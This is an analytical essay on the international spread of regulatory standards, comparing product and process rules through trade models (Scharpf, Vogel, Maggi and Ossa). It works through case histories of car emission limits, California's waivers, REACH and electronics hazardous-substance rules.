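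Scharpf did not expect two standards to work for welfare or labour relations, where even rich countries disagreed about the form the rules should take. German unions relied on laws that courts could enforce, while British unions and employers both wanted to keep the law out of wage bargaining. In his model of such cases, each country ranks its own system first, no agreement second and the other country's system last. The main obstacle is then this disagreement rather than cost, so a cheaper standard does not remove it.

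### When the pressure is weak

Scharpf's prediction depends on how much a rule costs, how easily production can move and whether buyers care how goods are made. By 1997 he had acknowledged limits on all three points. He accepted Vogel's point that most environmental rules add little to production costs. He also estimated that more than half of all jobs in modern economies were in sheltered trades serving local customers. An expensive rule on dry cleaners, for example, is unlikely to send their customers abroad. Scharpf expected the most pressure on rules that substantially raised costs for industries facing foreign competition, and he did not expect a general race to the bottom in environmental rules.

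Taxes on mobile capital were more vulnerable than environmental rules. A government taxes profits to raise money, so a tax that drives firms away defeats its own purpose. Luxembourg had recently lowered its company taxes because foreign banks might move to Ireland. But environmental rules are meant to reduce pollution, and voters may be glad to see a polluting factory go. Scharpf noted that governments had kept some of these rules despite knowing that they would drive certain kinds of production abroad.

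Some buyers also care how firms make things. Scharpf's examples were union labels on American clothes, the German "Blue Angel" label for greener products and the boycott of Shell petrol over the company's plan to sink the Brent Spar oil storage platform at sea. If enough customers will pay for cleaner production, a strict rule no longer puts firms at a disadvantage.

The extra cost of clean steel may be small for the final buyer but large for the company that buys the metal. If a car contains a tonne of steel, clean steel adds $20 to its cost, which few drivers would notice. But a carmaker that uses 500,000 tonnes a year saves $10 million by choosing dirty steel, and drivers cannot know which kind it used unless someone reliable tells them.

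### Why Scharpf found the division too coarse

In 2001, Scharpf reviewed research on EU policy, including projects at his own institute, the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Societies in Cologne. Most of the research supported his expectations. For example, one project studied seven EU directives on employment conditions, and all seven set only minimum standards, which poorer countries could accept and richer ones could exceed. Other cases did not fit a simple division between products and processes.

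Workplace safety was one exception, because factory rules often act as product standards for machines, such as rules on guards for factory presses. Manufacturers that want to sell the same machine in every country benefit from common rules, which helped explain why some EU directives on workplace safety offered high protection.

The line between product and process standards is even less clear for services, because customers often consume a service while someone is performing it. A rule on how a barber works also affects what the customer gets. Governments can also regulate foreign firms that come to work on their territory. An EU directive of 1996, which Scharpf had discussed earlier, let countries require visiting firms, such as builders, to pay at least the local minimum wage.

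In financial markets, rules on how banks and stock exchanges operate became stricter as competition grew. Investors did not want to lose money to insider trading, and European firms wanted access to American capital, which came with strict American rules. Similarly, after the outbreak of BSE (mad cow disease), consumers cared about what farmers fed their cattle. Scharpf thought such concern could set off a race to the top, because producers in countries with weak rules would fear a boycott.

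Equal pay for men and women is a production rule that consumers cannot see in the goods they buy, but it spread because the EU's founding treaty included a clause on it. France had secured the clause because it feared that its own equal pay law would put French firms at a disadvantage. The Court and the Commission could then enforce and extend the rule without asking member governments to vote on it again. Scharpf found mixed results for women, since some rulings also struck down special protections for them.

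Poorer countries did not always have weaker rules, either. One of the institute's projects found that some southern European countries had stricter employment laws on the books than the northern welfare states. These southern governments had less reason to block a demanding EU standard, although a law may mean little if nobody enforces it.

European governments also had trouble agreeing on some product standards. They never agreed on a common electrical plug, because households and businesses had already installed so many incompatible sockets. They struggled to agree on a shared system for licensing medicines, despite strong support from large drug companies, and eventually created a central European licence alongside the national ones.

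Scharpf kept a narrower version of his claim. He still expected EU governments to agree only on modest standards when a process rule would significantly raise costs "without affecting the quality of the product in the eyes of the consumer". Looking back in 2010, he thought the simple model had worked well overall, though he accepted that some policies fit neither category.

Under the narrower claim, whether a standard counts as a product or a process standard depends partly on what buyers care about. Cattle feed was a process matter when shoppers ignored it and became a product matter once they worried about it, though farmers might be feeding their animals as before. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because whenever a strict process standard spreads, the theory's defenders can say that buyers must have cared about it. A fair test needs separate evidence of what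 buyers cared about before the standard spread.

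## Five possible causes of the difference and what each predicts

Pollution limits on steelworks might stay local because buyers ignore how mills make steel, because the smoke falls near the plant, because foreign inspectors need permission to enter, because importers can seldom refuse the steel, or because a company can run clean and dirty mills at the same time. All five facts hold for steel, so studying steel alone cannot show which matters.

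### What each cause predicts

Process standards may stay local because buyers don't care how firms make a product. If so, a trustworthy label could spread a standard without any new law, provided buyers care about the method once they know about it. The standard should spread sooner among consumer brands than among materials that factories sell to one another. None of the other causes implies that a label alone would change how foreign factories work. This explanation would be wrong if a process standard spread widely among firms whose customers would not pay more for it. Researchers can use field experiments on labels to test whether customers would pay more.

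People's purchases are a poor guide to the policies they want. Grossman, McCalman and Staiger note in *The “New” Economics of Trade Agreements* (2020) that people who object to a production method on cultural or religious grounds probably also care how firms make the goods that others buy. Such a person might buy the cheapest eggs, since one shopper's choice changes little, but still vote for a ban on cages, which would change what everyone buys.

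Governments may also leave foreign factories alone because the harm falls on foreigners. Steelworks provide a test of this because they emit both sulphur dioxide, which mostly harms people in the region, and carbon dioxide, which warms the whole planet. For both gases, buyers can't detect the emissions in the metal, inspectors would have to visit the plant, and the company could clean up one mill without changing its others. If importing governments set conditions on carbon but not on sulphur, the location of the harm is the most likely reason. This explanation would fail if governments restricted imports as often over harm that never reached their own residents as over harm that did.

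Animal trapping looks like such a case, because the animals suffer in the exporting country. The explanation could still fit if the distress of people who dislike cruelty counted as harm to the importing country. *Are Trade Agreements Good For You?* (Maggi and Ossa, 2020) treats child labour this way and calls it a global moral externality. But if moral objections count as harm, almost any import restriction fits the explanation, so a useful test has to count only physical harm.

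If the cost of verification keeps process standards local, they should spread when checking becomes cheaper, even if buyers, harms and laws stay the same. The explanation would fail if standards stayed local after monitoring became cheap, or spread while it remained expensive. Verification costs less per unit when the producer is large. If inspecting a steelworks that makes 2 million tonnes a year cost $200,000, that would add 10 cents a tonne, compared with $20 for the cleaning itself. Checking on a trapper who sells 200 pelts a year might cost $2,000, or $10 a pelt. For a large plant, getting permission to enter is probably a bigger obstacle than paying the inspectors, and an importer that can refuse the plant's goods can demand that permission.

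If process standards stay local because trade law stops governments from refusing goods over how they were made, new import conditions should appear soon after a treaty or court ruling permits them. Governments under different trade rules should also treat the same goods differently. The explanation would fail if governments that had the right to refuse goods on these grounds rarely used it.

The economist Arnaud Costinot found that legal rules matter even for product standards. He compared national treatment, under which a country must apply the same rules to imports as to domestic goods, with mutual recognition, under which it must accept goods that meet the exporting country's rules. In his model, governments under national treatment regulate harms too slight to justify a rule, while governments under mutual recognition leave some harms unregulated that do justify one. Trade law has generally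 treated pollution rules for steelworks as if mutual recognition applied.

Finally, if process standards stay local because companies can divide their production by country, those standards should spread when a single production line supplies both strict and lax markets. A steel company with several mills, by contrast, can supply the strict market from its cleanest mill and keep selling steel from the dirtier ones elsewhere. The explanation would fail if standards spread just as readily through companies that can separate their production as through those that can't. Companies cannot divide a merger by country, and *The International Antitrust Paradox* (2026) presents a model in which the strictest major regulator determines the outcome of mergers everywhere.

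### Four test cases

The table shows whether each cause, taken alone, predicts that an importing country's rule will spread to foreign producers.

| Cause | Steelworks sulphur | Medicine manufacture | Carbon emissions | Animal trapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer indifference | Stays local: steel buyers look at price and grade | Spreads: patients want pure drugs | Stays local unless buyers will pay more for low-carbon goods | Spreads if fur buyers object to cruel traps |
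| Harm at the place of production | Stays local: smoke harms people near the plant | Spreads: impure drugs harm patients in the importing country | Spreads: warming reaches the importing country | Stays local: the animals suffer abroad |
| Costly verification | Stays local unless the plant admits inspectors | Stays local: inspectors must visit foreign factories | Stays local unless the plant admits inspectors | Stays local: nobody can watch every trap |
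| Legal limits | Stays local: importers must accept the steel | Spreads: trade law groups these rules with product standards | Depends on environmental exceptions | Depends on exceptions for animal life and public morality |
| Divisible production | Stays local: each mill can follow local rules | Spreads if one factory supplies many countries | Stays local: a company can export its cleanest output and sell the rest elsewhere | Spreads if trappers don't know which country will buy a pelt |

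All five causes predict the same outcome for sulphur, so the most common example in the literature supports them equally. The other three cases help distinguish them. Only costly verification predicts that rules for drug factories will stay local. For carbon, the location of the harm predicts that rules will spread, while buyer indifference and divisible production predict that they will stay local. For trapping, the location of the harm instead predicts that rules will stay local.

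Rules that spread abroad are better evidence of which obstacles matter than rules that stay local. Any one of the five obstacles might be enough to keep a rule local, so we can't tell from a local rule which one was responsible. But if importing countries' rules govern foreign drug factories, the cost of inspecting a factory is not enough by itself to stop a rule from spreading.

### Product rules with and without harm to other people

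Economists have built some of these causes into formal models of trade. Grossman and colleagues modeled product rules with two countries whose consumers want different versions of the same goods. Firms can sell a different version in each country, but their design costs rise the more the versions differ. Shipping is also expensive, so firms sell more at home and design mainly for buyers there.

In the earlier carmaker example, a second version cost $150 million however much it differed from the first. If the cost instead grows with the difference, a company may keep two versions but make them more alike. Suppose a carmaker scores its designs for cleanliness out of ten, and its home sales are most profitable at a score of 2. Selling a car with a different score at home costs the company $4 million times the square of the distance from 2, and keeping two designs costs $4 million times the square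 of the gap between them. If a foreign market requires a 6, the company does best by selling a 4 at home. If the requirement rises to 8, it does best by selling a 5. The stricter foreign rule makes cars at home cleaner, even though the company still builds two versions and the home country's law stays the same.

Grossman and colleagues first assumed that each buyer cares only about the version she buys. Firms then choose the best designs for the world as a whole without any regulation, provided trade is free and a subsidy offsets their markups. The result also assumes that a product's design doesn't change how sensitive its buyers are to price.

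Governments in the model still want to regulate imports. If a government makes imports less suited to its own consumers, some foreign firms close and domestic firms replace them. Consumers at home gain because they pay for less shipping, and consumers abroad lose. A government can also gain at the other country's expense by forcing imports closer to its own consumers' tastes. Under a free trade agreement that does not limit product rules, each government tightens its rule for imports until no more extreme design is possible or one country has lost its whole industry.

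Requiring the same rules for imports and domestic goods doesn't solve the problem, because governments then choose standards that are too far apart and firms spend too much adapting their products. Mutual recognition solves it, provided each government can approve at least two versions and firms can export versions they don't sell at home.

The results change when one person's purchase harms others in the same country, as a dirty car does. Grossman and colleagues represent this with a parameter, ξ, between 0 and 1. When ξ is near 1, a buyer cares almost entirely about the version she buys. When it is near 0, she cares almost entirely about what everyone else buys, so she has little reason to choose the cleaner car but would benefit from a rule that made everyone do so. Because firms respond to what people buy, they adapt their products too little to each country's needs, and governments have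 to set binding standards.

Mutual recognition now fails because a government can help its own firms by relaxing the standard for their exports, while people in the importing country suffer the harm. Product standards then face much the same downward pressure as factory rules, even though an inspector could still test the goods at the border. The model therefore supports Princen's point that a strict country needs the legal right to refuse goods that fail its standard.

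### Why producers agree on product standards and clash over factory rules

Maggi and Ossa asked what happens when producers lobby over both product and process standards. Their model has many countries, each too small to affect world prices, with no tariffs left between them. Governments give extra weight to producers' profits, and all the harm stays in the country where people use or make the good. Cleaner versions cost more, but buyers can't tell them from dirty ones.

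When a small country tightens a product standard, its consumers pay the full cost. Producers neither gain nor lose, because they can sell elsewhere for the same net price as before. When the country tightens a process standard, its own producers pay, because they still have to sell at the world price. They therefore lobby against process standards.

The formulas for the standards that each country sets alone show the difference:

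Product standard: *e* = −σ/2 + √((σ/2)² + 1/*a*)

Process standard: *z* = −ε/2 + √((ε/2)² + (1 + γ)/*b*)

Here *e* and *z* are the permitted dirtiness of the product and of the factory, so lower values mean stricter rules. σ and ε measure how strongly demand and supply respond to price, and *a* and *b* measure how much residents mind pollution from using and making the good. The strength of the producer lobby, γ, is the extra weight the government gives to profits, and it appears only in the formula for the process standard.

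Lobbies influence both kinds of standard when governments negotiate a common agreement. If many countries loosen their product standards together, goods become cheaper, demand rises, and producers everywhere earn more, so their lobbies all push for looser product standards. With production-process standards, each lobby wants loose rules at home and strict ones abroad, because strict foreign rules reduce its competitors' output and raise the world price. The lobbies' efforts therefore partly offset each other.

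The table gives the permitted dirtiness in identical countries when σ, ε, *a* and *b* all equal 1, treating each kind of standard separately.

| Extra weight on profits (γ) | Product standard, set alone | Product standard, by agreement | Process standard, set alone | Process standard, by agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 1.64 | 2.00 | 1.64 |

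The best level for the world as a whole is 0.78 in both cases. Without lobbying, countries acting alone set standards that are slightly too strict, because they ignore the pollution they shift abroad. With strong lobbying (γ = 5), an agreement loosens the product standard from 0.62 to 1.64, which is much further from the best level. It tightens the process standard from 2.00 to 1.64, which is still too loose but an improvement. Agreements on process standards can also do harm when lobbies are only moderately strong, because the standards countries set alone may already be close to the best level.

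When Maggi and Ossa put both kinds of rule in one model, an agreement always moved them in opposite directions. With strong lobbies, it loosened product standards and tightened process standards. The published version, *The Political Economy of International Regulatory Cooperation* (2023), also finds that agreements on product standards deregulate too much when lobbies are strong, while agreements on process standards tighten the rules and make people better off.

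In the model, foreign ownership of factories weakens the pressure to loosen process standards, because a government cares less about profits that go to foreigners. In the numerical example with γ at 1, if foreigners own half of each country's industry, the process standard that a country sets alone tightens from 1.00 to 0.62. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing factory rules in industries with many foreign owners to those in industries with few.

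Some of the five causes are assumptions of Maggi and Ossa's model, in which buyers are indifferent, the harm is local, and a country's process standard applies only to factories on its own soil. Divisible production cannot explain the results, because the model leaves out the fixed cost of making separate versions. The results arise because a product standard applies to everything on sale in a country, including imports, while a process standard applies only to domestic producers. Maggi and Ossa set aside bans on selling goods with a high carbon content or goods made by children. By their reasoning, a ban on selling dirty steel would act like a product standard, since buyers in the importing country would pay for the cleaner process and foreign mills would have to meet the same rule as domestic ones.

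### The challenge to Vogel

Vogel expected exporters who already meet a strict foreign standard to want the same law at home, but they might prefer to get rid of the foreign standard. Suppose the earlier carmaker sells 600,000 cars in the strict country and 400,000 at home, all to the strict design. A strict law at home would be worth at most $120 million a year to it. If the strict country dropped its rule, the company could save $300 on each of its million cars, or $300 million a year, although competition would force it to pass some of the saving on to buyers. Its competitors in the strict country would also save money and might join it in asking for the change.

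Vogel's argument therefore works best when exporters take the strict country's rule as fixed. If trade negotiators can change the rule, Maggi and Ossa's model predicts that the same companies will try to weaken it. They cite the public uproar in Europe over proposals to allow chlorine-washed chicken, which the EU had banned for food safety reasons. The uproar shows only that people feared a trade deal would weaken the standard.

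The California effect works through markets without any agreement, so the model does not test it directly. The model also has no large country like the United States or group of countries like the EU, and no exporters who have already paid to redesign their products. Maggi and Ossa expect that a large country acting alone would also have some reason to loosen its product standards, because the extra demand would raise the world price for its producers. Negotiating might then do less damage by comparison. They also acknowledge that adding fixed costs of compliance might change their main conclusions "in major ways".

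In *Harmonization...What Else?*, Maggi and Mrázová (2024) included those fixed costs in a later model of product standards. They found that countries may settle on the same standard without an agreement, which fits Vogel's emphasis on the cost of separate versions. But the shared standard may be inefficient, and an agreement might then do more good by letting standards differ. Their results gave only limited support to the fear that corporate lobbying leads to harmful harmonisation.

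Producers don't always want the lowest possible standard. Berti and Falvey (2011), in *Does Trade Weaken Product Quality Standards?*, modelled goods whose quality buyers can't judge before they pay. Producers of such goods gain from a minimum standard because it gives buyers a reason to trust the product, but they prefer a lower standard than consumers do. In the model, opening to trade always raised the exporting country's standard. The importing country's standard could rise or fall, but it rose if regulators gave enough weight to society's overall welfare.

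These models differ in what they predict companies will ask for, so lobbying records could help test them. Vogel's account predicts that exporters will support strict product rules when lobbying their own legislatures, while Maggi and Ossa's predicts that they will oppose the same rules in trade talks. A company might do both if it asks for a strict law at home only after failing to weaken the foreign one.

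## Case histories of car and chemical standards

Case histories can establish who acted first, which companies lobbied and what they asked for, but not how typical a case is, because scholars tend to write about standards that spread. The history of one country can't show what its government would have done without the foreign rule. Cars are also a favourable case for Vogel's argument, because a second design is expensive and a few exporters often dominate a country's industry.

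### The American limits of 1970 and Japan

In 1970 the US Congress ordered carmakers to cut exhaust emissions by about 90 per cent. The limits per mile were 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide, 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons and 0.4 grams of nitrogen oxides (Saikawa 2013, *Policy Diffusion of Emission Standards*). Carmakers had until 1975 to meet the carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon limits and until 1976 to meet the nitrogen oxide limit.

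Carmakers did not yet have the technology to meet the American emission limits, and Congress delayed and relaxed them in 1977. Saikawa dates full implementation to 1983. Medhi (2009), in *Regulatory Matters*, writes that the rules moved so quickly that manufacturers installed pollution controls that soon wore out. Countries that regulated later avoided that expense.

The limits still pushed foreign carmakers to develop cleaner engines. In 1972 Honda showed that its new engine could meet the 1975 limits without a catalytic converter, a device that turns exhaust pollutants into less harmful gases. Meanwhile, American manufacturers were telling Congress that they needed more time.

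Japan tightened its own limits soon after the American decision and put its strict limit on nitrogen oxides into force in 1978, before the United States did. Exports can explain only part of this. In 1978, Japanese carmakers could sell cars in America that emitted more nitrogen oxides than Japan allowed, so they did not need the Japanese limit to protect an investment they had already made. Toyota and Nissan, the largest exporters, asked for a delay. Smog in Tokyo had made air pollution a major political issue, which probably explains the 1978 limit better than exports do.

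The early start may have helped Japanese industry. *The Competitive Effects of U.S. and Japanese Auto Emission Standards*, by Campbell and Madrid-Crost, argues that strict limits gave Japanese carmakers an early foothold abroad and more time to learn (cited in Naimoli, Kodjak and colleagues, 2017, *International Competitiveness and the Auto Industry*). But Japanese cars also used less petrol, and oil prices rose sharply in the 1970s, so it is unclear from their sales how much the exhaust limits contributed.

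### France's veto and Germany's change of position

European governments negotiated their exhaust limits through the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe. According to Saikawa, Germany and Britain proposed copying the American limits, but France vetoed the proposal and Europe adopted more moderate ones. Vogel's argument predicts this division, since Germany and Britain were large car exporters while France sold few cars in the United States.

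Germany returned to the American limits in 1983, after its forests had begun to die. *Germany's Program Addressing Motor Vehicle Air Pollution* (1985) describes the government's decision to apply them to private cars from 1989. Anyone who bought a compliant car before then would pay no road tax for two to ten years, depending on the car's size.

German carmakers already fitted catalytic converters to cars for the American market. They had been wary of a rule that applied only in Germany, but came to support strict limits for the whole European Community (the forerunner of the EU). French and Italian firms, which specialised in small cars, resisted because a converter raised the price of those cars by a larger percentage. Britain now opposed the American approach too, because its government hoped that engines burning less fuel would make converters unnecessary and British carmakers by then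 sold far fewer cars in America.

A compromise in 1985 set strict emission limits for large cars and weaker ones for small cars. In 1989 the European Parliament pressed governments to accept small-car limits equivalent to the American ones, and by 1993 all new petrol cars in the Community needed catalytic converters.

According to the economic historian Grace Ballor, the common limits came from cooperation between officials and companies as the single European market was being created. Officials wanted one car market and a stronger industry. Carmakers wanted to build the same car for every member state, which they could not do if each government set its own limits.

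The German case therefore supports Vogel's account of what exporters want, but the government started the process. It acted because of the forests, and the industry then had a reason to seek the same rule for its French and Italian competitors. The rule also reached France and Italy through common legislation, which Vogel and Kagan treat separately from the California effect.

### Canada's twelve-year gap

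Canada kept its 1975 emission limits for cars when the United States tightened its own, and did not catch up until the 1988 model year. In the meantime, carmakers sold Canadians cars with less pollution-control equipment than the American versions had. Canada should have been one of the easiest places for American limits to spread, because a 1965 agreement let carmakers ship vehicles and parts across the border duty-free, and factories in Ontario built cars for both countries.

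Carmakers could make a separate version for Canada by keeping the same body and leaving out some equipment or adjusting the engine differently. If this saved $150 a car, a company selling 300,000 cars a year in Canada would save $45 million. It would keep two versions if the separate parts and testing cost less than that. Cars built on the same assembly line therefore don't always meet the same standard.

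Canada later wrote its exhaust regulations to refer directly to the American code. This made it easy to keep up with stricter American rules, but Canada must act to keep a limit that the United States drops.

### Two explanations for China's limits

China adopted European exhaust limits in 2000, although it had few car exports to protect. Until the early 1990s, according to Saikawa, its carmakers produced almost entirely for Chinese buyers and sent their few exports mainly to developing countries without such limits. The government allowed foreign companies to own at most half of a joint venture and required these ventures to buy at least 40 per cent of their parts locally.

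Saikawa interviewed eighteen managers in the car industry, ten researchers, eight local officials and five professors in 2008 and 2009. They told her that companies with cleaner technology had lobbied for the European limits, while many domestic firms strongly opposed them. She argues that the companies felt pressure both from importing countries that had limits and from competitors in other exporting countries. The central government wanted cleaner air and a stronger car industry, and it adopted the limits once it was sure they would not damage the industry.

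The interviews are good evidence that companies disagreed, but they took place eight or nine years after the decision. By then China exported many more cars, which may have made exports seem more important to the decision than they had been.

Saikawa and Urpelainen, in *Environmental Standards as a Strategy of International Technology Transfer*, argue that a developing country with a promising car market and plenty of foreign investment can use exhaust limits to make foreign companies bring in newer technology. Their statistical analysis links foreign investment in the car industry to the adoption of limits. They say pressure from export markets cannot account for China's decision, because Chinese manufacturers could not compete abroad.

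This explanation fits the timing better, because China attracted foreign carmakers before it became a significant exporter. It also fits a Vietnamese newspaper report that Saikawa quotes. Carmakers in Vietnam, many of them foreign-owned, could meet strict limits, the newspaper reported, "but they won't exert themselves unless the government forces them to".

The two accounts overlap, since a foreign joint venture might lobby for a rule its local competitors could not meet while the government wanted the same rule as a way to obtain technology. Saikawa and Urpelainen would expect a large country with foreign-owned factories to adopt limits even without exports, but in Vogel's account, manufacturers would then have no reason to ask for them.

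Chinese officials continued to link exhaust limits to industrial strength. Naimoli and colleagues report that when China tightened its limits in December 2016, the official Liu Bingjiang said the change would help Chinese carmakers compete abroad. In their review, they found good evidence that environmental rules lead firms to innovate, but much less evidence that the innovation covers the cost of compliance.

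Medhi's interviews with regulators, researchers and manufacturers in India and South Korea suggest that limits also spread because regulators chose ones that existing technology could meet. Countries open to trade and foreign investment could obtain that technology more easily. Catalytic converters also required unleaded petrol, because lead ruins them, so India introduced the two together in its largest cities in 1995. In 1999 India's Supreme Court, in a case about Delhi's air, ordered new private cars there to meet European limits, so Indian carmakers did not have to ask for them.

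### California's power to set its own limits

In 1967 Congress barred states other than California from setting their own exhaust limits. It let California apply for waivers because the state had begun controlling car pollution a decade earlier, as Judge Beryl Howell recounts in *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026). Since 1977, other states have been able to adopt California's limits if they copy them exactly, so carmakers face at most two sets of American limits.

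The Environmental Protection Agency has granted California more than 100 waivers and fully refused only one. Seventeen other states and the District of Columbia follow at least some of California's rules. California's air regulator estimates that states following them account for 39.7 per cent of new cars and light trucks.

In February 2025 the EPA sent three of the waivers to Congress under the Congressional Review Act, which lets the Senate repeal regulations by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes most bills need. The EPA had previously said that waivers were not regulations, and both the Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress, and the Senate parliamentarian agreed. Congress voted to repeal them anyway, and President Trump signed the repeal on 12 June 2025. California lost the power to end sales of new petrol-only cars by 2035, to require growing sales of zero-emission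 trucks and to enforce its newest nitrogen oxide limits for heavy engines. The Act also bars the EPA from reissuing substantially the same waivers unless Congress passes a new law.

California and ten other states have challenged the repeal in court, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *California v. United States*. At a February 2026 hearing, the judge said some of their claims faced "a significant challenge", according to Law360's *State of California et al v. United States of America et al*. The case was still pending in November.

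The EPA sent Congress four more waivers in June 2026, the oldest from 2009, and another two in July. According to Guillén (2026), in *EPA sends more California waivers to the GOP buzzsaw*, repealing the June group would leave carmakers without any federal or state limits on greenhouse gases from exhausts. Saikawa wrote in 2013 that no country had ever rescinded its car emission standards. She was studying carbon monoxide, hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides, and the American retreat on greenhouse gases shows that her observation does not hold for all exhaust limits.

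On 2 September Howell ordered the EPA to restore the situation that existed before June (Shepardson 2026, *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules*). Senate Republicans asked an appeals court to overturn her ruling on 4 November. By then the Senate had effectively run out of time to vote on the waivers under its simple-majority procedure (Shepardson 2026, *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling*).

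California therefore entered December 2026 without the three waivers that Congress had repealed, but with the four older ones still in force while the appeal continued. In *Why the EPA Is Attacking California’s Clean Car Standards (Again)* (2026), David Reichmuth of the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for cleaner cars, calls the older standards a possible backstop because carmakers already meet them. These standards would stop cars from getting dirtier but would not require the cleaner fleet that California had planned.

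In June 2025, California's requirement ended because the state lost the legal authority to exclude cars that did not meet it. The state had no fewer car buyers and could still test cars as easily as before. This supports Princen's point about the right to refuse goods, although California depends on Congress for that right and an independent country would not.

Carmakers' behavior also fits Maggi and Ossa's model better than Vogel's. Toyota, General Motors and others lobbied for relief from California's rules before the 2025 repeal, even though they had long built cars to its earlier limits. Meeting a requirement to sell electric cars costs much more than adding a catalytic converter, and it depends on what customers will buy. Oil refiners also opposed the waivers, since they sell less fuel if the rules work.

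### Voluntary promises after a waiver disappears

When the first Trump administration withdrew part of a California waiver in 2019, Honda, Ford, Volvo, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with the state to keep reducing emissions. They had already invested in cleaner cars and expected demand for electric ones to grow. The next administration restored the waiver in 2022.

California tried to secure a similar promise from truck makers in 2023. Its Air Resources Board (CARB) announced that the leading manufacturers would meet its standards for trucks sold in the state even if a challenge to its authority succeeded. In return, CARB promised at least four years' notice of new requirements and three years of stability, and agreed to match the federal nitrogen oxide limits for 2027.

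The promise did not last. After the 2025 repeal, Daimler Truck, International, Paccar and Volvo told the Federal Trade Commission, which had opened an antitrust investigation, that the agreement was unenforceable, Heavy Duty Trucking reported. They also sued California. According to TTNews, the four companies accounted for 99.9 per cent of American retail sales of the heaviest trucks in 2024.

California sued them in turn for breach of contract. On 31 October 2025 a federal judge appointed by President Biden blocked the state from enforcing the agreement while the companies' case continued (Nieves 2025, *Federal judge blocks Calif. from enforcing zero-emission truck sales deal*). She treated California's lawsuit as an attempt to enforce standards for which the state had no waiver, including a zero-emission requirement for 2036. The Climate Litigation Database shows that both sides were still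 filing arguments in March 2026.

The carmakers of 2019 had reason to expect that a later administration would restore the waiver, while the truck makers faced a repeal that only Congress could reverse. Electric trucks also cost far more than diesel ones, so a company that kept the promise might lose sales to one that did not. Firms may follow a rule voluntarily when they expect it to return or have already paid to comply, but the truck makers had little reason to do so.

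### How other countries copied REACH

The EU's chemicals law, REACH, took effect in 2007. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it and supply information about its hazards, or it cannot sell the substance in Europe. Larger volumes require more tests. REACH also lets the EU restrict dangerous chemicals and require permission to use the worst ones.

Testing before sale is a process standard, since an inspector can't tell by examining a solvent whether anyone studied its effects on fish. But under REACH, the EU can keep a chemical off the market until it is registered. Because of this, and because it protects European users, REACH resembles the rules for medicines more than emission limits on steelworks.

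American chemical companies and the US government lobbied against REACH while the EU was drafting it, and the final version required less testing of low-volume chemicals than earlier proposals had. Maggi and Ossa would expect such lobbying from exporters that still have a chance to change a foreign rule. The United States reformed its chemicals law in 2016 but did not adopt REACH's general requirement to supply test data.

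South Korea passed a similar law in 2013, which took effect in 2015. Companies with European registrations already had some of the data they needed. Suppose tests on a chemical cost $500,000 and preparing a Korean registration costs $50,000. A company that has registered in Europe pays only the $50,000, while a local competitor may have to pay for both or buy access to the data. In principle, this gives exporters a reason to support a Korean law.

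Korea's chemical law resembles REACH, but the European market alone doesn't explain why the government passed it. Korean business groups opposed the law as too expensive. The government also had a strong domestic reason to act, because investigators had linked disinfectants for household humidifiers to fatal lung disease in 2011.

Korea's copy of the EU rules was also incomplete, at first requiring registration only for new chemicals and 510 listed existing ones. A 2018 amendment extended the duty to all existing chemicals sold in amounts of at least a tonne a year, with deadlines running to 2030. Korea was stricter than the EU on new chemicals, requiring full registration from 100 kilograms a year. It raised that threshold to one tonne in 2025, after companies complained about the cost. Korea thus moved closer to the EU standard by tightening its rules on existing chemicals and relaxing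 those on new ones.

China revised its rules on new chemicals in 2010, and consultants began to call them "China REACH", which overstates their resemblance to the European law. China required test data for new substances but did not impose a general duty to register the tens of thousands already in use, the most ambitious part of REACH. It had also regulated new chemicals since 2003, before the EU adopted REACH.

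The EU has had difficulty strengthening REACH. The European Commission promised a revision in 2020 and planned to propose it in 2022, then postponed the proposal to 2023 and later to 2025. By the end of 2025 it had postponed the proposal again, to 2026, and was presenting it partly as a way to simplify the law for a struggling industry. The proposal would then need approval from the European Parliament and national governments, so companies still follow the original system as amended.

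The delays look like regulatory chill, although high energy prices had also hurt European chemical companies and made new costs harder to defend. REACH applies to chemicals made in or imported into Europe, but not to what foreign competitors sell elsewhere, so a European firm that exports much of its output can still complain that testing costs put it at a disadvantage.

### Hazardous substances in electronics

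EU limits on hazardous substances in electronics spread more fully than REACH did. From July 2006, the EU restricted lead, mercury, cadmium, hexavalent chromium and two groups of flame retardants in most new electrical goods. Each uniform material in a product, such as the solder on a circuit board, could contain no more than 0.1 per cent of a restricted substance by weight, or 0.01 per cent for cadmium. Inspectors can test for these substances in the finished product.

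A manufacturer cannot easily remove lead from only some of its products. Common lead-free solders melt at about 217°C, compared with 183°C for the usual tin-lead solder, so factories must adjust their equipment and use components that withstand more heat. A factory making both versions must also keep their parts and solder separate. Many electronics companies switched entire production lines to lead-free solder because that cost less than running separate lines for the two versions.

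The European standard also spread to buyers that the law did not cover, because suppliers no longer found the old version worth making. Aircraft and weapons makers preferred leaded solder because they had decades of evidence about its reliability, but their suppliers increasingly made only lead-free components. Some of these buyers had to pay to have parts converted back.

South Korea adopted limits on the same six substances in a law that took effect in 2008. California banned certain display devices that exceeded the European limits for heavy metals, but it did not adopt the limits on flame retardants.

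China's rule took effect in March 2007 and covered the same six substances. At first, manufacturers only had to label products and disclose which parts contained the substances. Binding limits were to apply to products on an official list, but China did not enforce them until 2019, for twelve types of product, including refrigerators, televisions and mobile phones. The 2007 rule exempted goods made for export, which already had to meet the foreign buyer's rules.

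For twelve years, Chinese factories could supply lead-free goods to Europe while other firms legally sold leaded ones in China. Even when the European market is important to exporters, their government may take years to require a standard that they already meet voluntarily.

### Hormone-treated beef

The European ban on hormone-treated beef has applied to imports since 1989. The United States never adopted a similar ban, and American farmers use the hormones because they help cattle gain weight faster on less feed. The US government responded to the European ban with tariffs on European goods.

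The United States also challenged the ban at the WTO. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the EU for not basing the ban on an adequate risk assessment. The EU kept the ban and carried out further studies. In 1999 WTO arbitrators allowed the United States to impose tariffs on $116.8 million of European exports a year, their estimate of the American trade lost to the ban.

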